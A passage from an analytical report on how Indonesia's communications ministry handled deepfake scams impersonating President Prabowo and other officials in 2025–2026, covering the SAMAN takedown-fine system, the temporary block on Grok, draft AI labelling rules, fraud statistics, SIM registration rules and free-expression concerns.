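The ministry was still labelling other false claims about the president. Komdigi's *Laporan Isu Hoaks* (2025), its daily hoax report for 30 October, labelled a video claiming that Prabowo had freed the actor Ammar Zoni from prison a "hoax". Another entry that month, compiled by Central Java's communications office (Diskomdigi Jateng, 2026), covered an AI-made video purporting to show the journalist Najwa Shihab becoming a minister. In both entries the ministry took its finding from TurnBackHoax, a website run by the Indonesian fact-checking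 organisation Mafindo. Mafindo had found that the Najwa video was made with AI and traced a screenshot to television footage of a real cabinet reshuffle.

The ministry's labels therefore depended partly on how much Mafindo, a non-governmental group already under strain, could check. Its co-founder Aribowo Sasmito told AFP that his team was finding new deepfake scams every week and that the fakes were becoming harder to recognise. "The challenge is the volume of these scams," he said in the version The Jakarta Post published as *Victims swindled by scams using President Prabowo deepfakes* (2025).

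The police had better technical means of examining the videos in their own cases. Indonesia Sentinel reported that the Central Digital Forensics Laboratory, part of the criminal investigation agency, had analysed AMA's material to confirm the use of deepfakes. A laboratory report can be used as evidence at trial, but it comes too late to warn people who see a video in its first few days.

### What stayed online

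After the two arrests, AFP's journalists still found dozens of deepfakes of the president on TikTok under the hashtag "Prabowo shares blessings". They identified at least 22 TikTok accounts that had promoted the same scheme since he took office. One account, with more than 77,000 followers, drew 7.5 million views with a single fabricated video of Prabowo handing out money. Another had posted 100 videos since January, most of them deepfakes of him offering cash.

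These figures are a minimum because they include only what one team of journalists found. They also don't show how many of the accounts were collecting fees or how many viewers paid. But if even one view in 100,000 had led to a payment, the most popular video would have produced 75 victims, nearly seven times as many as police attributed to AMA.

TikTok told AFP that it had removed one of the scam videos and the account behind it, and that it would keep removing content that broke its rules against misleading posts. Meta owns both Instagram, where the November clip appeared, and WhatsApp, where victims dealt with the fraudsters, but it did not reply to AFP's request for comment. AFP disclosed that both companies pay it to check posts for false information.

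### Why removal did little

Taking down a video, or even arresting the person who posted it, did not end the fraud because others could easily repeat JS's method. He found his material with a simple search. Removing his copy would have left the videos he had downloaded, and any other copies, online. Opening a new account took only a new name and phone number, and the fraudster did not have to know how to use AI.

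Removing a video also did nothing to stop the fraud once a viewer had contacted the scammers on WhatsApp. The public video served as an advertisement, and the deception that cost people money took place in the chat. Komdigi's crawler could search public posts but had no comparable view of private messages, and the ministry's takedown procedure covered content on platforms, not scammers' requests for money.

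The money then moved through ordinary channels. The evidence police seized from AMA was mostly phones, identity cards and bank details, which, unlike a deleted video, could link a suspect to payments. Blocking a phone number or freezing an account would stop a fraudster from collecting money until he got another one, even if copies of the video remained online. The ministry could not do all of this alone, because it required quick cooperation between platforms, telephone companies, banks and police.

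Even so, early removal would have reduced the number of possible victims. Removing one account after journalists asked about it was too limited and too late to do that.

### The same method with other faces

Fraudsters also used deepfakes of Khofifah Indar Parawansa, the governor of East Java, to advertise motorbikes that were not for sale. The Indonesian National Police reported in April 2025 that officers had arrested three suspects in Pangandaran, West Java.

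In August 2025, a scam used a deepfake of the entertainer Raffi Ahmad to offer a prize of 100 million rupiah. The OECD's *Deepfake AI Scam Impersonates Raffi Ahmad for Fraudulent Prize Scheme* lists reports that Raffi told the public it was a hoax. One outlet also warned of a version that used video calls and could empty a victim's bank account. Such calls are harder to debunk than posts because fact-checkers may have no public copy to examine.

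A deepfake of Yogyakarta's governor, Sri Sultan Hamengku Buwono X, circulated on WhatsApp in July 2026 and directed people to pay for goods before receiving them. According to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Video of Yogyakarta Governor Used in Scam*, the local government confirmed that the video was fake and warned the public. In August 2026, Liputan6's *Hoaks Catut Nama Prabowo Subianto, dari Pembelian Uang Kuno hingga Bantuan Dana* still listed promises of aid money and a claim about buying old currency among the hoaxes that used Prabowo's name.

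## Rules, removals and the ministry's capacity, 2025 to 2026

Komdigi's main new tool in 2025 was SAMAN (*Sistem Kepatuhan Moderasi Konten*, or Content Moderation Compliance System), which lets the ministry fine platforms that ignore takedown orders. SAMAN operates under a decree the ministry issued on 18 October 2024, two days before Prabowo took office, according to the law firm Makarim & Taira S.'s *Update on Fines and Content Takedowns for Online Platforms in Indonesia* (2025).

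### How SAMAN works

Under SAMAN, the ministry first sends a platform an order listing the web addresses to remove. If the content stays up, the platform gets a first warning and can still avoid a fine by complying. At the second warning it must commit in writing to paying a fine, and at the third the ministry can block the service. The deadlines in Antara News' *Kemkomdigi perkuat perlindungan masyarakat di ruang digital lewat SAMAN* (2025) match those of the 2020 platform regulation, so SAMAN added a fixed procedure and a formula for the fines rather than new deadlines.

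The formula takes account of the type of content, how many people have seen it and how far it might spread. The company's sales, number of users and record of obeying earlier orders also count.

During a pilot year that ended on 28 October 2025, SAMAN covered only pornography, gambling, terrorism, illegal financial activity, and illegal food, drugs and cosmetics. Sexual deepfakes would have counted as pornography. Fake offers of government aid might have counted as illegal financial activity, although the ministry's example of that category was unlicensed lending. A faked political speech did not fit any of the categories. After the pilot, the system was due to cover all prohibited content, including false information.

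### The Sri Mulyani video and the August 2025 protests

In August 2025, while the pilot was still running, a fake video spread in which Sri Mulyani, the finance minister, seemed to call teachers a burden on the state. On 19 August she denied saying this in her 7 August speech at a science and technology convention. Tempo's *Sri Mulyani Denies Video Calling Teachers State Burden* (2025) quotes her calling the video "a result of deepfake", but also reports her saying that someone had spliced together clips of the real speech. Splicing does not require AI, so the video may have been an ordinary edit. The Indonesian headlines collected in the OECD's *Deepfake Video Falsely Portrays Indonesian Finance Minister, Spreads Misinformation* (2025) mostly repeat the word "deepfake".

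On 25 August hundreds of people protesting against the pay and perks of members of parliament clashed with police in Jakarta. Two days later Angga Raka Prabowo, a deputy communications minister alongside Nezar, said the government had summoned Meta, TikTok and other platforms. He cited the Sri Mulyani video and old riot footage presented as new. *Indonesia urges TikTok, Meta to act against harmful online content* (Teresia, 2025) reports that he wanted platforms to moderate or remove disinformation, pornography and gambling without waiting for a government request. The penalties he listed ranged from reprimands to removal from the register of platforms.

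Angga blamed disinformation for stoking anger and spurring the protests, but that was only part of the explanation, because the dispute over parliamentary pay was real. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Elites vs. Ordinary People* argues that the fakes spread because they matched existing economic grievances. It adds that online outrage turned into street demonstrations after a police vehicle killed Affan Kurniawan, a motorcycle taxi driver.

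TikTok suspended live streaming in Indonesia at the end of August, after Angga announced the summons. Alexander Sabar, Komdigi's director general for digital space supervision, said TikTok made the decision itself, and TikTok called it voluntary (Tempo's *Indonesian Ministry Addresses TikTok's Limited Live Streaming Feature* (2025)). The timing makes it hard to know how much government pressure contributed. The suspension also stopped people from broadcasting the protests live on TikTok, and those broadcasts had little to do with deepfakes.

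### The fine against X and the block on Grok

The ministry's dispute with X in the following weeks concerned pornography, which the SAMAN pilot did cover. Komdigi imposed a fine with its second warning on 20 September 2025. X had neither paid nor officially replied by the deadline, so the ministry sent a third warning on 8 October, according to VOI's *Komdigi Sends Third Warning Letter To X For Not Paying Administrative Fines* (2025). APSN (2025), a site that republishes Indonesian news, put the fine at up to 78.1 million rupiah (about $4,700).

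Komdigi went much further on 10 January 2026 and temporarily blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. People were using Grok to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Alexander said initial findings showed that Grok lacked effective safeguards against making pornography from photographs of Indonesian residents (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*). Indonesia was the first country to block the chatbot, and Malaysia followed a day later.

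Unlike takedown orders, which target individual copies, the block targeted a tool for making deepfakes. The ministry relied on Article 9 of the 2020 platform regulation, under which a service must not contain, facilitate or spread prohibited information. "Facilitate" is broad enough to cover an image generator, so the ministry did not need an AI law.

The block did not fully work at first. Ashri (2026), in *Pemblokiran Sementara Grok dan Alarm ”Deepfake” di Indonesia*, reported that the newspaper Kompas tried Grok two days after the block began and got answers both on Grok's website and through X. Only paying subscribers could use the image tools freely, but xAI had introduced that restriction itself the week before. Many X users also complained that their direct messages had stopped working. The minister, Meutya Hafid, had not explained which parts of Grok the block covered or how long it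 would last.

On 1 February Alexander announced that the ministry was conditionally restoring access to Grok. Antara News' *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* reported that X Corp had promised in writing to strengthen safeguards, restrict some features and tighten enforcement. Alexander said the ministry would keep checking these measures and could block Grok again, but his reported remarks include no standard that X had to meet.

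Septiaji Eko Nugroho, who chairs Mafindo, supported the block. He told Kompas that University of Florida research had identified 19 AI "nudification" apps and that the government should block those too.

### Presidential regulations and AI labels

AI-specific rules took much longer. The government had planned to issue its AI regulation in 2025 but postponed it to early 2026, according to The Jakarta Post's *AI rules pushed to 2026 as govt charts next move* (2025). Komdigi was working on two presidential regulations, one of which would set out a national AI roadmap. VOI's *Komdigi Boosts Two AI Presidential Regulations* describes the other as covering safety and security, while later reports call it a regulation on AI ethics.

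A draft of the ethics regulation dated 27 January 2026 covered data providers and the developers, providers and operators of AI systems (Mondaq, 2026). A month later, Kuniawan (2026) reported in *Indonesia's AI regulatory ambitions will face enforcement realities* that the regulation would require labels on AI-generated content, and that experts warned it was still unresolved who would enforce it. A labelling requirement could make companies mark the output of their image and voice generators, but fraudsters could crop out a visible mark or use a tool that did not add one.

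Drafting ended on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs announced completion of drafting* (2026). The next day Nezar said the text had passed review by other ministries and was awaiting the president's approval, according to MLex's *Indonesia to pursue AI law after presidential regulation lays groundwork* (2026). The government was still preparing the rules on 20 October, according to the headline of Wicaksono (2026), *Indonesia Siapkan Aturan Etika AI dan Peta Jalan Nasional*. Antara News' *Govt stresses need to verify social media information, check accuracy* (2026) reported that on 23 October the ministry called on platforms to be more open about their use of AI. This was a request rather than a rule, and the labelling duty was almost certainly still a draft in early December.

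A full AI law is further away. On 17 November Dave Laksono, a deputy chairman of parliament's Commission I, asked for an AI bill to go on the 2027 legislative programme and said Indonesia still had no specific AI regulation. Bob Hasan, who chairs parliament's legislation body, replied that the bill could go on the short-term list only if its supporting academic paper was ready, and would otherwise go on the medium-term list (Putra, 2026, *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027*).

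### Fraud totals and phone numbers

On 25 November 2026 Meutya published figures on online fraud for the period from 20 October 2024 to 19 November 2026. Antara News' *Indonesia tackles 67,578 pieces of fraudulent online content* (2026) gives the main ones:

| What the ministry counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Fraudulent content handled on social media and websites | 67,578 |
| Reports about phone numbers | 103,940 |
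| Reports about phone numbers: impersonation | 17,631 |
| Reports about phone numbers: scams | 15,292 |
| Reports about phone numbers: extortion and threats | 19,422 |
| Reports to the bank account checking service | 196,624 |

None of these figures isolates AI content. The impersonation reports, for example, could include cases where someone texted a victim while pretending to be an official. "Handled" may not mean removed. The first total averages about 89 items a day, but it doesn't show how long each item had been online.

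Ministerial Regulation 7 of 2026 targets the phone numbers that fraudsters need in addition to deepfake videos. It requires biometric verification when a customer registers a SIM card, to make anonymous numbers harder to obtain. Mobile operators must also block a number suspected of use in crime within 24 hours of a request from the ministry's helpdesk. Because the deadline starts with that request rather than the victim's report, a slow helpdesk could still leave a fraudster with days to collect money.

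This approach suits the Prabowo aid scams better than removing videos one at a time. But a fraudster could use a SIM registered by someone else, and blocking the SIM may not immediately close a WhatsApp account already opened with it.

### Detection tools

According to Usman, the ministry had no detection technology of its own in 2024. In September 2025, Nezar asked platforms to offer a free feature for checking whether content was made with AI, according to Antara News' *Govt urges digital platforms to provide feature to detect AI content* (2025). The page also links to a story headlined "Indonesian govt, CSOs to develop tool to detect deepfakes", but it is unclear whether they completed it. By July 2026, the ministry was promoting verification tools for public use.

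Komdigi's daily hoax reports still relied heavily on fact-checks by others. The report for 30 October 2025 has seven entries, all labelled "hoax". Three rely on TurnBackHoax, two on Kompas, one on the news site Detik and one on a post by the Health Ministry. The first entry in the 22 August report also came from TurnBackHoax, and the first in the 12 September report came from Kompas.

Only one entry on 30 October identifies a video as AI-made. In the video, Purbaya Yudhi Sadewa, Sri Mulyani's successor as finance minister, appears to offer aid money through Facebook. Kompas had run the video through Hive Moderation, an online detection service, which found that AI had generated the voice. Kompas also traced the picture to a photograph on Wikipedia. The ministry repeated these findings and reported no test of its own.

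The ministry can reuse other organisations' fact-checks quickly. Judging by the dates in the links, the TurnBackHoax and Kompas articles it used on 30 October were at most a day old. Many Indonesians may also trust an independent fact-checker more than a ministry when a claim concerns the government. But the ministry has little to publish until someone else has investigated. Automatic detectors have limits too. If Sri Mulyani's explanation was right, a voice detector might have passed her video as authentic, because the words came from a genuine recording.

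Deepfakes of Purbaya kept appearing. In June 2026 the Finance Ministry used its own Instagram account to deny another offer of grants (Nugraha, 2026, *Video of Minister Purbaya Urging Public to Register for Grant Assistance*).

### Staff and budget

The ministry's published totals show more about its workload than its resources. It blocked 2.8 million items between 20 October 2024 and 16 September 2025, of which 2.1 million involved gambling, according to Databoks' *Kominfo Blocks 2.1 Million Pieces of Content Until September 2025* (2025). That is about 8,400 items a day, or 84 per person every day of the year if the team still had the 100 people who worked with the AIS crawler in 2023. Software and lists of known sites must have done much of the blocking.

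The ministry's high totals for gambling do not show that it could handle deepfakes at the same rate. About 1.93 million of the gambling items were on websites and IP addresses. A gambling site is usually easy to recognise, but identifying a fake speech requires somebody to find out what the person actually said.

The claim that the ministry has too few people is plausible but hard to test without figures for the staff and money assigned to deepfakes. Budget constraints may limit automation. Makarim & Taira S. note that platforms can ask to connect their systems directly to SAMAN, but the ministry first assesses whether its budget and technology allow it.

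### Leverage over foreign platforms

X had no office or liaison officer in Indonesia when the ministry fined it, although Alexander described both as fundamental obligations for foreign platforms. A fine of a few thousand dollars gave such a large company little reason to respond. Blocking Grok, by contrast, led to written promises in about three weeks.

X and xAI made those promises while regulators in Britain, India and the European Union were also pressing them, so the ministry can't take all the credit. Blocking one chatbot was a much easier decision than blocking TikTok or Instagram would be, since each has more than 100 million accounts in Indonesia. A market that large gives the companies a strong reason to cooperate, but it also makes a complete block damaging for the government.

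Meutya said in February 2026 that "when platforms take traffic and profits from Indonesia", they must obey its law, according to VOI.

### Integrity

In 2024 police arrested ministry staff accused of shielding gambling sites from blocking. The accusations did not involve deepfakes, but the same thing could happen with any kind of removal, because an employee who helps decide what to block can be paid to leave something out.

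SAMAN may reduce this risk a little. The think tank CIPS describes it as a central portal for managing takedown requests and monitoring violations, so an employee would find it harder to quietly drop a case after an order had gone out. It offers less protection if the employee never enters the case. Outside auditors could look for missing cases by comparing public complaints with the orders staff sent.

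### The criticism that the powers are too broad

Free-expression groups worry, by contrast, that the ministry will have too much removed. Nenden Sekar Arum, director of the Southeast Asia Freedom of Expression Network (SAFEnet), criticised SAMAN in November 2025, soon after the pilot ended. She objected to vague grounds such as "disturbing the public", wording that the Asia Internet Coalition had also opposed in the 2020 regulation. She said platforms might delete anything ambiguous, including legitimate criticism, because they faced fines of up to 500 million rupiah for each item (Shabrina, 2025, *Komdigi's SAMAN system raises concerns over freedom of expression*).

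The formula for the fines supports her argument. It takes into account a post's views and potential spread, so a platform faces the greatest risk when a disputed post is popular. It also includes the platform's record of obeying orders, which could discourage the platform from contesting doubtful ones. However, the fine that X ignored was far below the maximum, and some companies may refuse to pay.

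Nezar replied in Antara News' *Ministry prepares strategy to combat algorithmic disinformation* (2026) that the ministry moderates content under existing mandates and laws. He said it respected free expression "as long as it does not lead to slander, disinformation, and hate speech". That leaves open who decides what counts as disinformation, which was SAFEnet's concern. When the ministry announced SAMAN, Meutya said it had studied similar rules in other countries. Antara's report cited laws in Germany and France, as well as Malaysia's 2018 Anti-Fake News Act, which Malaysia had since repealed.

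Both criticisms can be true. If a ministry can order removals on broad grounds but relies on others to identify fakes, it may act late against a deepfake and also have a genuine video removed by mistake. SAFEnet wanted clearer definitions and public participation in drafting the rules. Clearer definitions would also help platforms recognise which AI content they had to remove.

### Preparations for 2029

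It is unclear whether Komdigi has reached any agreement with KPU and Bawaslu on AI for the 2029 elections. The Constitutional Court's 2025 ruling on candidates' pictures already applies. But if parliament leaves the AI bill on its medium-term list, the campaign could begin before an AI law is in force.

False claims about the 2029 race have already started. One of the seven entries in the ministry's report for 30 October 2025 was about a poster in which a party official supposedly proposed Gibran and former president Widodo as running mates. The official's party denied it, and the ministry took the denial from Detik's reporting.
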